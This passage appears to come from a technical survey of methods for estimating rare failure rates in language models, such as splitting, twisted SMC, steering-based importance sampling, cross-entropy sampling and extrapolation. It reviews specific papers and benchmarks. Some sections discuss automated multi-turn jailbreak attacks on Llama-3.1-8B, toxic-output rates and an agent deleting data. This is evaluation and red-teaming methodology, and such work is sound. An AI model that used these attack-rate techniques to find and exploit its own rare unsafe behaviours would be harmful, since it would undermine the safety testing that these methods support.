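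A sample of 3,700 random prompts was too small to measure the rarest failures. At a failure rate of 0.000233, a sample of that size contains 0.86 failures on average, and 42 percent of such samples contain none. Direct sampling would need about 140,000 prompts to match what splitting could achieve with 3,700 and perfect moves. Splitting would then be 38 times as efficient, but this is the best case and applies to only a few of the results.

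Eshra and colleagues checked four of the open-weight cases against direct sampling, with five independent runs of RARETRAP for each. The average for each case, and most of the individual runs, fell inside the 95 percent intervals from direct sampling. This is good evidence that RARETRAP works at rates direct sampling can reach. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only in that range and say they have not validated much rarer estimates.

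Another of their experiments suggests that single runs are less precise than the last column of the table implies. They raised the length limit for four models, which can only lower the true failure rate. But the estimate rose from 0.93 percent at 20,000 tokens to 1.5 percent at 100,000 for Nemotron-Nano-9B, and from 0.39 percent at 20,000 tokens to 0.76 percent at 32,768 for Qwen3-14B. With perfect moves, each of these estimates would have a relative error of 12 to 14 percent, and gaps this large would be unlikely. Correlated moves could explain the gaps, as could a new random draw of *Q* and the rotations, which would change the reference distribution.

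### How much depends on the prompts

Eshra and colleagues say that replacing the surrogate can change an estimate by up to a factor of 100, but the largest change in their main results is about 60-fold. Nemotron-Nano-9B gave overlong answers 54.5 percent of the time with prompts built from its own embeddings, but only 0.93 percent of the time with prompts from Qwen3-0.6B. Prompt length also affects the estimate, which fell from 1.0 to 0.09 percent for Qwen3-14B when prompts went from 20 to 80 tokens. Some of that difference may be sampling error, since each figure seems to come from a single run.

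Eshra and colleagues recommend using one fixed surrogate to compare models. This gives every model the same test, but the outcome can still depend on the choice of surrogate. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B had similar repetition rates on prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, 5.7 and 5.0 percent, but on prompts from Qwen2.5-0.5B their rates were 0.61 and 0.09 percent, a sevenfold difference.

In a separate test, they replaced the map with a simpler random projection that ignores how the embeddings are distributed. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the median answer fell from the 20,003-token cap to 592 tokens. They consider it an advantage that their own map usually produces more severe behaviour. This helps find failures, but it's a poor reason to choose a reference distribution, because a distribution chosen this way makes failures look more common. They do say that none of these rates estimates how often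 a failure would occur in real use.

### GA-AMLS: splitting over activations

Parulekar and Liu tested their sampler, GA-AMLS, on ARC's benchmark, where a failure means that a target token is the model's highest-ranked next token after a string of random tokens. The sampler doesn't produce prompts. The models are transformers with one, two or four layers, far smaller than any commercial model. Parulekar and Liu picked 256 target tokens for each of eight input distributions, with failure rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

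Each particle is a vector of 512 activations, taken just before the model converts them into a logit for every token. The severity score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, and a failure occurs when the score reaches zero. Each score takes little computation because only the model's last step runs. The sampler uses 2,000 particles, keeps the highest-scoring 40 percent at each level and makes 900 moves per particle. Estimating a failure rate of one in a billion takes about 23 levels.

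To fit the distribution that the moves need, Parulekar and Liu record the activations from 65,536 random inputs and rescale them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They then treat each coordinate as an independent draw from a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. If one input in a billion causes a failure, a sample of 65,536 almost never contains one, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tails. They chose that shape using tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, which are high enough to check by direct sampling.

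The strongest baseline was quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), which recombines parts of different activations as if they were independent. The next table gives average losses, where lower is better. Parulekar and Liu devised the loss scale so that estimates of zero still get a finite loss.

| Layers | GA-AMLS, equal penalties | QLD, equal penalties | GA-AMLS, underestimates penalised more | QLD, underestimates penalised more |
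|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, GA-AMLS did better in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. The four exceptions were random hexadecimal characters and random English words on the two larger models. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS estimates are closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low, so the method does much worse when underestimates carry a larger penalty. The right half of the table is more relevant to safety because underestimates are the more worrying error when checking whether a dangerous failure is rare enough.

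The rarest reference rates are uncertain because they come from about 4.3 billion random inputs. At a rate of one in a billion, that sample contains about four failures, which gives a relative error of 48 percent. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens with few recorded failures, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model, even with equal penalties. Among tokens with at least 2,000 recorded failures, a rate of about one in two million or more, QLD did better on the two- and four-layer models. GA-AMLS does better mostly at rarer rates, though its advantage remains for tokens with 50 to 200 recorded failures, whose reference rates are uncertain by at most 14 percent.

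### When repeated runs agree on a wrong answer

Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 targets. The five estimates for a target usually differed by less than 26 percent. The errors varied far more between targets, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and input distribution. A tester who saw only the five runs would think the estimate was precise even when it was thousands of times too low.

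Poor moves don't seem to be the main cause. The acceptance rate stayed near its target, and in the runs Parulekar and Liu examined, a particle's score became unrelated to its earlier values within a few dozen of the 900 moves. Changing the fitted distribution made a large difference. They repeated the estimates for 12 target tokens on the two-layer model with random hexadecimal input, and counted how many came out at least 1,000 times too low. With a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 did. With Student-t distributions of 10, 5 and 3 degrees of freedom, which have progressively heavier tails, the counts were 6, 1 and 0. The main experiments used 5 degrees of freedom.

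The error also went away when they kept 5 degrees of freedom but let all the coordinates take extreme values together. On the other two input distributions, the choice hardly mattered. The test shows that the assumed tails alone can change an estimate by a factor of 1,000, but with only 12 tokens per distribution, it doesn't identify the best fit.

The proof that SMC estimates are unbiased doesn't help here, because it concerns the distribution that the particles follow. GA-AMLS starts from real activations, but its moves follow the fitted distribution. Using more particles or moves would only give a more precise estimate of a slightly different quantity.

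GA-AMLS also takes 800 to 1,000 times as much arithmetic as QLD. One GA-AMLS estimate takes about as much arithmetic as 8 million ordinary model runs, judging by the arithmetic reported for the two-layer model and assuming that the baselines that search over text used the benchmark's usual 65,000 runs. If one input in a billion causes a failure, 8 million random inputs would almost certainly contain no failures, so GA-AMLS has an advantage over random sampling for a single very rare token.

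But each random input counts towards the estimates for all 256 target tokens. The same total computation for those targets would be enough for about two billion random inputs. Direct sampling would then have a relative error of about 22 percent for a probability of one in 100 million and 70 percent for one in a billion, both much smaller than the typical errors of GA-AMLS.

### SCARCE: learning the severity score

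Wang and colleagues' method, SCARCE, learns a severity score from labelled examples, for cases where the tester doesn't have a good one. A neural network turns each example into a vector, and a simple formula, which they call a ruler, scores new vectors by how close they are to the known failures. One ruler measures how far a vector lies along the line from the average normal example to the average failure. Another measures the distance to the cluster of failures. The rest of the method is ordinary subset simulation. Their paper uses "SMC" to mean simple Monte Carlo (direct sampling), not sequential Monte Carlo.

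The first test of SCARCE used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A random change to an image counted as a failure if it altered the classifier's answer. The researchers made a million random changes to each image to get reference rates and data, picked the five best of 13 rulers on one set of images, and tested those five on 100 others. The average failure rate was 0.40 percent. The five rulers' estimates differed from the reference rates by an average of 0.0011 to 0.0015 percentage points. Conventional subset simulation gave an average estimate of 0.96 percent, and its error was about 400 to 500 times as large.

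That comparison is weak evidence, because the conventional method was clearly badly set up. Wang and colleagues blame a threshold that counted too many images as failures. SCARCE also used between 660,000 and 715,000 queries per image, about two thirds as many as the reference. For an image with the average failure rate, 660,000 direct samples would contain about 2,700 failures and give a relative error of 2 percent. The experiment shows that a learned score can guide the sampler correctly, but failures this common don't require a rare-event method.

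### A jailbreak rate with a known scaling factor

The language-model experiment estimates how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives an unsafe answer when a small fraction η of its users are attackers. An automated attacker made repeated attempts over up to 20 turns, and a judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labelled the answers. The data covered about 2,000 requests, roughly half of them harmful. SCARCE worked on the judge's hidden states, each reduced to 64 numbers. With a ruler based on the direction in which these vectors vary most, the average relative error was 2.6 percent across five turns and values of η from 0.001 to 0.1.

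The failures in this experiment are not rare in the data, where attacks succeeded in 5 to 25 percent of cases. Wang and colleagues got the low overall rates by multiplying these success rates by η, assuming that ordinary users cause almost no failures. A tester who knows η can do the same multiplication without simulation, and Wang and colleagues calculated their reference values this way.

The confidence intervals for those reference values have an average half-width of about 28 percent, so Wang and colleagues describe the 2.6 percent as agreement within the uncertainty of the reference, not as accuracy. An estimate can agree this closely with such an uncertain reference if both rely on the same labels and so share the same errors. The way SCARCE corrects its estimates makes such shared errors likely.

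The error depended heavily on the choice of ruler. A rotated version of the line between averages had the smallest error on MNIST, but its average relative error on the language-model data was about 4,000 percent. For cases without reference values, Wang and colleagues propose choosing the ruler by how rarely normal examples get failure-like scores. This measure ranked six families of rulers in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but with only six families the 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 1.

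### Does calibration assume the answer?

In the language-model experiment, the simulation doesn't estimate the failure rate directly. It estimates how often the score exceeds a threshold. Write *A* for that event and *T* for a true failure. To get from one to the other, Wang and colleagues multiply by a constant that they calculate from labelled data:

$$P(T)=P(A)\cdot\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(A\mid T)}$$

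The numerator is the precision, the share of high-scoring cases that are real failures. The denominator is the recall, the share of real failures that score high. By Bayes' rule, their ratio is exactly *P*(*T*)/*P*(*A*), so knowing the constant means knowing how the failure rate compares with the rate of high scores.

Suppose a tester labels 10,000 random cases and finds 20 failures and 50 high scores, with 15 cases that are both. The precision is 15/50 and the recall is 15/20, so the constant is 20/50, or 0.4. The same labels already give a failure rate of 20/10,000, or 0.2 percent, with a relative error of about 22 percent. The extra computation for the simulation would barely improve this estimate. Even if the simulation measured the rate of high scores perfectly, the calibrated estimate would still have a relative error of about 20 percent, because the constant depends on the same 20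 failures.

The tester could avoid this by calibrating on data in which failures are common, such as a collection of attacks. The recall may be the same on real traffic, but the precision depends on the number of harmless cases per failure. With η = 0.001, there are 999 ordinary requests for every attack. If an ordinary request is a thousandth as likely as an attack to score above the threshold, a constant calculated from attacks alone makes the estimate about double the true value.

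Wang and colleagues tested the transfer with a different style of attack, which succeeded 7.6 percent of the time. The ruler and its threshold still worked, but with the old constant the estimate was 58 percent of the correct value. When they recalculated the constant from labelled examples of the new attack, the error fell to about 3 percent. But those examples came from the same distribution whose success rate defined the correct value. Their intervals for these estimates leave out the uncertainty in the recalculated constant, and so does their proof that SCARCE rarely overestimates by a large factor.

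Calibration on the target distribution therefore assumes much of what the tester is trying to find out. It can still save labels if the score identifies failures almost perfectly. If 19 of the 20 failures in the example were among only 21 high scores, the relative error would fall from 22 to about 8 percent, as long as the tester could measure the rate of high scores precisely from a much larger unlabelled sample. When failures are so rare that the labelled sample contains none, recall can't be calculated and the constant is undefined.

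## Choosing between this method and its alternatives

Tempered SMC over prompts is most useful when random tests find no failures and a severity score can guide the sampler toward them. When a pilot run finds some failures, or when the tester cares about a single prompt, another method is often simpler or more precise. Some alternatives draw many prompts to estimate the failure rate over the whole suite. Others fix one prompt *x* and estimate *r*(*x*), the probability that a response to it is a failure.

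Averaging estimates of *r*(*x*) over randomly chosen prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, but it doesn't help find rare bad prompts. In the earlier example, ten of a million prompts always fail and cause half of all failures. Even exact values of *r*(*x*) for 1,000 random prompts would usually give half the true average, because 99 percent of such samples contain none of the ten.

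### Learning which slot values cause failures

The cross-entropy method learns a distribution *q* under which failures are more common, then uses it for importance sampling. Kim and colleagues applied it to their maths templates. Their *q* chooses each slot's value independently and starts out equal to the reference distribution π. In each of ten rounds, the program draws prompts from *q*, collects the ones that fail, and gives each the weight *w*(*x*) = π(*x*)/*q*(*x*). For every value *v* of slot *i*, it computes the weighted share of failures that contain that value:

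$$q_i'(v)=\frac{\sum_{x\ \text{fails}}w(x)\,\mathbf 1[x_i=v]}{\sum_{x\ \text{fails}}w(x)}$$

It then moves a tenth of the way towards this share, so the new slot distribution is 0.9*q*ᵢ + 0.1*q*ᵢ′. Without the weights, a value would look more dangerous in each round simply because *q* draws it more often.

Suppose a slot has 20 equally likely values and 82 percent of the failures contain one of them. On average, the probability of that value rises from 5 percent to about 13 percent after one round and 55 percent after ten. Failures are then nine times as common as under direct sampling, but the saving is much smaller. Write *c* for the share of failures that contain the bad value, *m* for the number of values, and *b* for the probability that the sampler gives to the bad value. If nothing else distinguishes failing prompts and failures are rare, the number of prompts needed for a given precision,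 relative to direct sampling, is

$$\frac{c}{mb}+\frac{(1-c)(1-1/m)}{1-b}$$

With *b* = 0.55 the sum is 0.46, a saving of 2.2 times. Most of the sum is the second term, from the 18 percent of failures with other values. The sampler draws these failures half as often as direct sampling would, and each has a large weight. If the learning continued until *b* reached 0.82, the sum would be exactly 1, and the tester would save nothing even though failures would be more than 13 times as common.

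One reason for defensive sampling is that it limits the weights. Kim and colleagues draw the final sample from (1 − λ)*q* + λπ, which is at least λπ(*x*) for every prompt, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. Without the mixture, the weights can get much larger. After ten rounds, each slot's distribution still contains 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, of the original one. A failing prompt whose values in six slots never appeared among the earlier failures could have a weight of 1/0.35⁶, which is more than 500.

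The limit also protects against a badly learned *q*. The variance depends on the average of *w*²*F*, which can't exceed *p*/λ when every weight is at most 1/λ. The final sample therefore needs at most about 1/λ times as many prompts as direct sampling. In the example with 20 values, λ = 0.5 raises the saving from a factor of 2.2 to 2.6, because it lowers the bad value's probability from 55 to 30 percent, close to the optimal 33 percent. Kim and colleagues tried λ of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and found broadly similar savings.

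### Why the savings range from none to 156-fold

With λ = 0.1, Kim and colleagues report 52 savings factors across models, templates and numbers of votes. The median is about 2.8, and six are above 10. The two largest are 156 and 17.

The best result, from a template on which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite keeps getting 35 × 43 wrong, shows how much stray failures reduce the saving. Of the failures tallied for this template, 81 percent contained the value 35. The saving was a factor of 1.06 with a majority vote over four responses, 2.75 with eight, and 156 with sixteen. Voting over more responses removes chance errors on other prompts and leaves the systematic ones. In the 20-value example, raising the bad value's share of failures from 82 to 99 percent would raise the saving from a factor of 2.2 to nearly 10.

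The failing prompts must also be concentrated in a small part of the template. Kim and colleagues measure how unevenly the failures are spread over each slot's values, on a scale from 0 (evenly spread) to 1. For the 156-fold result, the two most uneven slots scored 0.983 and 0.889. Those scores would fit a case in which nearly all failures share one of 60 values in one slot and one of 9 in the other, so the sampler can concentrate on 1/540 of the prompts. On another template, the same model failed 2.6 percent of the time, the failures were spread widely, and the savings ranged from none to 1.2-fold.

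These savings are somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues report the best result among many sample sizes and keep only settings whose 99 percent confidence intervals contained the true rate in 98 to 100 percent of repeated runs. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't choose settings this way. The templates also had few enough versions to run them all, so a tester could skip the sampling. The method would be more useful for templates with too many versions to run.

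Unlike SMC, this version of the cross-entropy method needs no severity score, and its final draws are independent, which makes the error easy to calculate. It also shows which slot values cause failures. However, it learns only from prompts that have already failed. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, ten rounds of 1,000 prompts have only a 10 percent chance of finding the first failure. Other versions use rising score thresholds, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out, but they need a severity score, as SMC does.

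Choosing slot values independently also wastes draws when failures depend on combinations. Suppose half the failures occur with values A1 and B1 in two slots, and the other half with A2 and B2. Even if *q* is perfectly trained, half its draws will be the harmless pairs A1–B2 and A2–B1. SMC copies whole prompts, so it keeps the combinations that cause failures together.

### Searching inputs or extrapolating activations

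Importance sampling over inputs is one of two approaches that Wu and Hilton compare on ARC's benchmark of rare target tokens. One version uses gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score, and the other uses MCMC.

The second approach, activation extrapolation, records the model's activations on ordinary random inputs, fits a simple description to them, and uses it to estimate how often the model would produce the target token. It doesn't search for inputs that produce that token. QLD, the method that competed with GA-AMLS, splits each activation into two parts and can combine the first part of any activation with the second part of any other, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion artificial activations.

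Suppose the model outputs the target token when *A* + *B* exceeds 8, where *A* and *B* are independent standard normal variables. The probability is about 8 in a billion, so 65,536 direct samples would almost certainly contain no such event. QLD pairs every sampled *A* with every sampled *B*, which gives 4.3 billion combinations, and about 33 of them exceed 8 on average. If *A* and *B* instead had a correlation of −0.2, the true probability would be about 60 times lower than QLD's estimate. More inputs would not correct this, because the error comes from treating *A* and *B* as independent.

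Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate than activation extrapolation, but QLD, an activation extrapolation method, performed better in a later comparison by Parulekar and Liu. The studies score estimates differently, and searches over text often return zero for the rarest targets, so the best choice depends on how much an estimate of zero matters. For safety, zero is the most misleading estimate, so QLD is a reasonable first check on a small open model. It is much less useful for failures that involve a whole response, because it applies only to the next token.

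### Steering the model towards failure

The other methods keep the prompt fixed and look for rare responses. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to its activations as it generates text. The vector is the average difference between activations on responses that show the behaviour and activations on responses that avoid it. They sample responses from the steered model and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model.

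This weight is a product with one factor per token, so it varies widely between long responses. If the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 37 percent of the actual sample size for 100-token responses, but only 0.005 percent for 1,000-token responses. Angell and colleagues reduce this variation by steering only the first part of a response and letting the original model finish it, which makes every later factor 1.

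Yang and colleagues report that their estimates match direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. The evidence is weakest at that end of the range. They note that the smallest nonzero reference rate was one in 10,000. That rate is a single harmful answer among the 10,000 sampled per request, so the reference itself has a relative error of about 100 percent. Much smaller estimates, such as the one in 8 million for Llama-3.1-8B, have no direct check.

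### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Twisted SMC also runs a population through a series of distributions, but each particle is an unfinished response and each level is a position in the text. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use a "twist function" ψ to predict how promising an unfinished response is. The distribution after *t* tokens is proportional to

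$$P(y_1,\ldots,y_t\mid x)\,\psi_t(y_1,\ldots,y_t)$$

where *P* is the original model's probability. If ψ is about 0.001 for one unfinished story and 0.000001 for another, and the two had equal values at the previous step, the first gets 1,000 times as many expected copies. The program tracks the normalising constants as before, so a poor twist function makes the estimate erratic but not biased.

The ideal twist function is the probability that an unfinished response will end in failure. Yang and colleagues point out that, before the first token, this probability is *r*(*x*) itself, so a tester who had the ideal function would already know the answer. Zhao and colleagues instead train an approximation by comparing failing responses with ordinary ones. When failure is yes-or-no and very rare, the tester needs another method to find failing responses to train on.

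An August 2026 paper by Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng, *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*, tries to solve this problem with a severity score. As Xun and colleagues describe it, the method trains the twist function on responses with progressively higher classifier scores. Like multilevel splitting, it can therefore start from fairly ordinary responses and work towards failures. It also has the same weakness, because a score that misses one kind of failure will misdirect the training.

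Yang and colleagues tested a simpler variant that looks two tokens ahead instead of learning a twist function. It generates 20 short continuations of each unfinished response and scores them by how probable the target token is. Across ten events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in a million, the variant was on average 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling. Repeated resampling had filled the population with copies of a few high-scoring openings. The result shows that looking only a short way ahead can work poorly, but the test didn't include trained twist functions, and Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method.

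Liu and colleagues included both trained twisted SMC and the steering method in their toxic-story experiment. Both produced toxic stories in about 45 percent of samples, compared with 0.001 percent for the original model. Yet both were less precise than direct sampling. The spread of their estimates over 40 runs implies efficiencies of about 0.5 for twisted SMC and 0.6 for steering. The weights were so uneven that producing more failures didn't help. These efficiencies are as uncertain as the ones for weighted ensembles.

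Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, but the results are hard to interpret. On a disinformation request, the steered model gave harmful answers 2.3 percent of the time and the original model 2.6 percent. Steering can't reduce the number of samples needed unless it makes failures more common, so it was probably badly tuned here. This request also doesn't need a rare-event method, because 1,024 direct samples would estimate a rate of 2.6 percent with a relative error of 19 percent.

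### Weighted ensembles and changing definitions

Liu and colleagues' own method, the weighted ensemble, always continues responses with the original model. Suppose 1,000 unfinished responses each have a weight of 0.001, and ten of them are in a promising group. The program gives that group 500 places, fills them with copies of the ten, and divides the group's total weight of 0.01 equally among the copies, so each has a weight of 0.00002. The remaining 500 places go to responses from the other 990, with a weight of 0.00198 each. At the end, the estimate is the total weight of the responses that fail.

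Weighted ensembles keep the weight of every group, so the tester can reuse the sample when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues set up each method for a strict toxicity threshold and then lowered the threshold, which raised the true rate for one prompt from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Estimates from the old samples were 61 percent too low for twisted SMC, 58 percent too low for the steering method, and off by 1 to 14 percent for the weighted ensembles. Twisted SMC and the steering method had concentrated on stories that met the old definition and rarely produced stories that met only the new one.

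This makes weighted ensembles attractive when people may later disagree about what counts as harmful, and they require no training. But they saved little on the toxic-story task, so they are unlikely to make a one-in-a-billion failure measurable.

### Tilted sampling and trained proposals

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use the same exponential weighting as tempered SMC, but apply it to whole responses. They run MCMC chains on distributions proportional to *P*(*y* | *x*)*e*^(β*s*(*y*)) for several values of β. Each move cuts the response at a random point and lets the model rewrite the rest. They then combine the samples from all the chains using the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, which estimates the distributions' relative normalising constants, rather than passing a population from one value of β to the next as SMC does. This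 works only if the distributions at neighbouring values of β overlap.

Yang and colleagues tested this approach on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The event was that a particular token appears in a ten-token response, and each estimate used 128,000 responses:

| True probability | Share of sampled responses with the token | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 in 10,000 | 0.10% | 6.0 in 10,000 |
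| 1.1 in 100,000 | 0.007% | 0.7 in 100,000 |
| 1.8 in a million | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 in 10 million | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 in 100 million | 0 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues blame moves that change only the end of a response. The table suggests another reason, which is that the tilt was too weak. In the first two rows, the token was only 1.7 and 6 times as common as in ordinary responses, so the chains were still producing nearly ordinary text. Yang and colleagues used β from 0.1 to 1.0 for every event without adjusting it. A tester who saw these hit rates would normally increase β. The usual check for agreement between chains didn't reveal the problem.

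Iterative Unalignment trains a copy of the model to fail more often, then uses that copy for importance sampling. It requires a surrogate, which is a smooth signal that rises on the way to failure. For the token events, the surrogate is the average log-probability of the target token. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original model so that the importance weights don't become too uneven. The program raises the penalty when the effective sample size falls below a target.

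For single tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, direct sampling needed more than 800 times as much computation as this method, even counting the training this method requires. Estimates only had to be within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95 percent of runs. For three tokens in a given order, direct sampling needed 35 times as much computation when the probability was about one in 800,000. At one in 10,000, this method needed more than twice as much as direct sampling, because training takes a large, fixed amount of computation.

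These are the largest savings for rare responses so far, but the surrogate fits the events almost perfectly. For an agent that deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command as a necessary but not sufficient step toward the failure. If the agent sometimes overwrites the data instead, the estimate will usually be too low.

### Extrapolating from commoner failures

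Jones and colleagues measure *r*(*x*) for a sample of prompts and use the highest values to forecast the worst prompts in a much larger deployment. If the worst of 1,000 prompts fails once in 10,000 tries and the worst of 10,000 fails once in 1,000, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 is about once in 100. This method needs no search, but it assumes that the trend continues and that the deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the sample.

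In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri vary the model instead. They mix the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe variant, measure the failure rate in mixtures where failures are common, and extrapolate to the original model. Suppose the failure rate is 20 percent when the less safe variant has a weight of 0.6 in the mixture, 2 percent at 0.4, and 0.2 percent at 0.2. Each 0.2 drop in weight divides the rate by ten, so the forecast for the original model, where the weight is zero, is 0.02 percent.

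Importance sampling from an unsafe model corrects each response with an exact weight, so its estimate is unbiased but can vary widely. Extrapolation gives much more stable estimates and works with any pass-or-fail test, including a whole red-teaming procedure. But Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern and may not hold in other settings. If the original model's rate were 0.002 percent, the forecast would be ten times too high, and more samples from the mixtures would not reveal the error. Extrapolation is therefore better for deciding which failures to investigate than for certifying that a failure is rare.

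### How faithful are the samplers?

A good estimate of *r*(*x*) requires a sampler that produces the same mix of failures as the original model. PosteriorBench, which Xun and colleagues released in November 2026, tests whether samplers do this. They sampled a billion responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, with 50 million for each of 20 real user prompts. They used simple text rules to label the responses for seven behaviours, such as using a certain swear word or a Chinese character. From these they chose 21 tasks in which the behaviour's probability was between one in 100,000 and one in ten.

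Each sampler had to show the behaviour in at least 10 percent of its responses. It was then scored by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the sampler's failures have exactly the same distribution as the real ones and grows as the two differ. No method achieved a low divergence with few model runs. Instructions and steering vectors stopped improving after about 100,000 runs, while their divergence was still high. Fine-tuning the model on real failures worked better, but it needed about a million runs to catch up. None of the earlier training methods, including the one used in twisted SMC, was clearly more efficient than this simple fine-tuning.

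Chatterjee and Diaconis showed in 2018 that importance sampling needs roughly *e*^*D* draws to estimate a failure rate, where *D* is the KL divergence from the distribution of real failures to the distribution of everything the sampler produces. For direct sampling, *D* = ln(1/*p*), so it needs roughly 1/*p* draws. One of the tasks asks what "get sandbagged" means and counts answers with the swear word, which occur about once in 18,000 responses. With the best automatically chosen instruction, the divergence was 25, so an estimate would need more than 10 billion draws, compared with about 18,000 for direct sampling, even though the instruction makes the word much more common.

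The fine-tuned model had a divergence of about 3 on this task, so a few hundred draws might be enough. But building the model took 3.7 million runs, three quarters of which were used to sample the original model. Those runs would contain about 156 real failures, enough to estimate the rate with a relative error of 8 percent. Fine-tuning is worthwhile if the tester wants many new examples, but here it adds little to the estimate of the rate.

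PosteriorBench gives each method only a yes-or-no label for each response and leaves out methods that need graded scores, such as adaptive multilevel twisted SMC. Xun and colleagues consider this setup closer to practice. The results are therefore a fair guide to what a tester can achieve without a severity score, but they don't measure how much a good one would help.

### Which method to use

A pilot run of a few hundred to a few thousand random tests is the best starting point in every case. If it finds enough failures, the tester can stop. Otherwise, the choice of method depends mainly on whether the failures come from unusual prompts or unusual responses, and on what could guide the search.

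| Situation | Method | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The budget covers about 100/*p* tests | Direct sampling | Failure rate over the suite, or *r*(*x*) | Too many tests when failures are very rare |
| A large template, and a pilot that finds some failures | Cross-entropy method | Failure rate over the template | Scattered failures remove most of the saving |
| Many possible prompts, a good severity score and workable moves | Tempered SMC or multilevel splitting | Failure rate over the reference distribution | Can miss a whole type of failure |
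| A small open model and a single output token | QLD | Probability of that token on random inputs | Assumes that parts of the activations are independent |
| One prompt, access to activations, and examples of the failure | Importance sampling from a steered model | *r*(*x*) | Uneven weights for long responses |
| One prompt, and enough failing responses to train a guide | Twisted SMC | *r*(*x*) | A poor guide fills the population with a few openings |
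| One prompt, and a definition of failure that may change | Weighted ensemble | *r*(*x*) | Small savings so far |
| One prompt, and a graded score for complete responses | Tilted sampling | *r*(*x*) | Chains may never reach the failures |
| One prompt, a failure rate below about one in 30,000, and a smooth surrogate | Iterative Unalignment | *r*(*x*) | Misses failures that the surrogate ignores |
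| No affordable way to observe the failure in the original model | Extrapolation | A forecast of the rate | The trend may not continue |

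## Estimating a rare failure rate from a subset of the test set

A tester who can't run the whole test suite can run a subset and scale up the result. If the suite is a fixed list without structure, no sampler beats random draws, so the tester has few other options. The scaled-up result is correct on average if the tester chooses the subset at random with known probabilities. The accuracy of a single result depends on how many failures the subset is likely to contain.

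### Weighting failures by inclusion probability

Number the items from 1 to *N*, and let *F*ᵢ be 1 if item *i* fails and 0 if it passes. Write *a*ᵢ for the item's inclusion probability and *S* for the subset the tester ends up with. The estimate counts each failure in the subset 1/*a*ᵢ times:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i\in S}\frac{F_i}{a_i}$$

A failing item that had a 1 in 50 chance of entering the subset counts as 50 failures. To see why this is right on average, let *I*ᵢ be 1 if item *i* enters the subset and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of *I*ᵢ over repeated selections is *a*ᵢ. Then

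$$\mathbb E[\hat p]=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{F_i}{a_i}\,\mathbb E[I_i]=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N F_i=p$$

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a paper from 1952. The proof does not require independent selection, so a tester may pick whole topics at random instead of single items. Every failing item must have a positive inclusion probability, because an item that can never enter the subset adds nothing to the average, and no weighting of the other items can make up for it. If responses are random, *F*ᵢ is the outcome of one response, and the estimate has an expected value equal to the mean of *r*(*x*) over the suite.

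With *K* failing items and independent selection, the relative standard deviation is

$$\frac1K\sqrt{\sum_{i\ \text{fails}}\frac{1-a_i}{a_i}}$$

The formula is also very accurate for random subsets of a fixed size when failures are rare. Only failing items appear in it, and those with small inclusion probabilities dominate the sum.

### Twenty failures in 100,000 items

Suppose 20 items in a suite of 100,000 fail, a failure rate of 0.02 percent. A random subset of 1,000 includes each item with probability 0.01, so each failure found counts as 100 failures in the estimate. About 82 percent of subsets contain no failures and give an estimate of zero. About 17 percent contain one failure and give an estimate of 100, which is five times too high. The rest contain two or more and give at least 200. The estimates average exactly 20 over all subsets, but no single subset gives an estimate near 20.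 The relative standard deviation is √(20 × 99)/20, or about 2.2.

The estimate improves only slowly as the random subset grows. The tester needs about 13,900 items for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure, 16,700 for a relative standard deviation of 50 percent, and 83,300 for 10 percent.

### Testing the suspicious items first

A classifier that takes little compute can make the subset much more informative. Suppose it screens all 100,000 prompts and flags 1,000, which include 18 of the 20 failures. The tester runs all the flagged prompts and a random 1,000 of the other 99,000. Flagged prompts have an inclusion probability of 1 and the others 1/99, so the estimated number of failures is 18 plus 99 for each failure found in the random sample.

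This estimate is unbiased, with a relative standard deviation of √(2 × 98)/20, or 0.7, compared with about 1.6 for a random subset of 2,000. But about 98 percent of the time, the random part contains neither of the two remaining failures, and the estimate is exactly 18. In nearly all other runs, it is 117.

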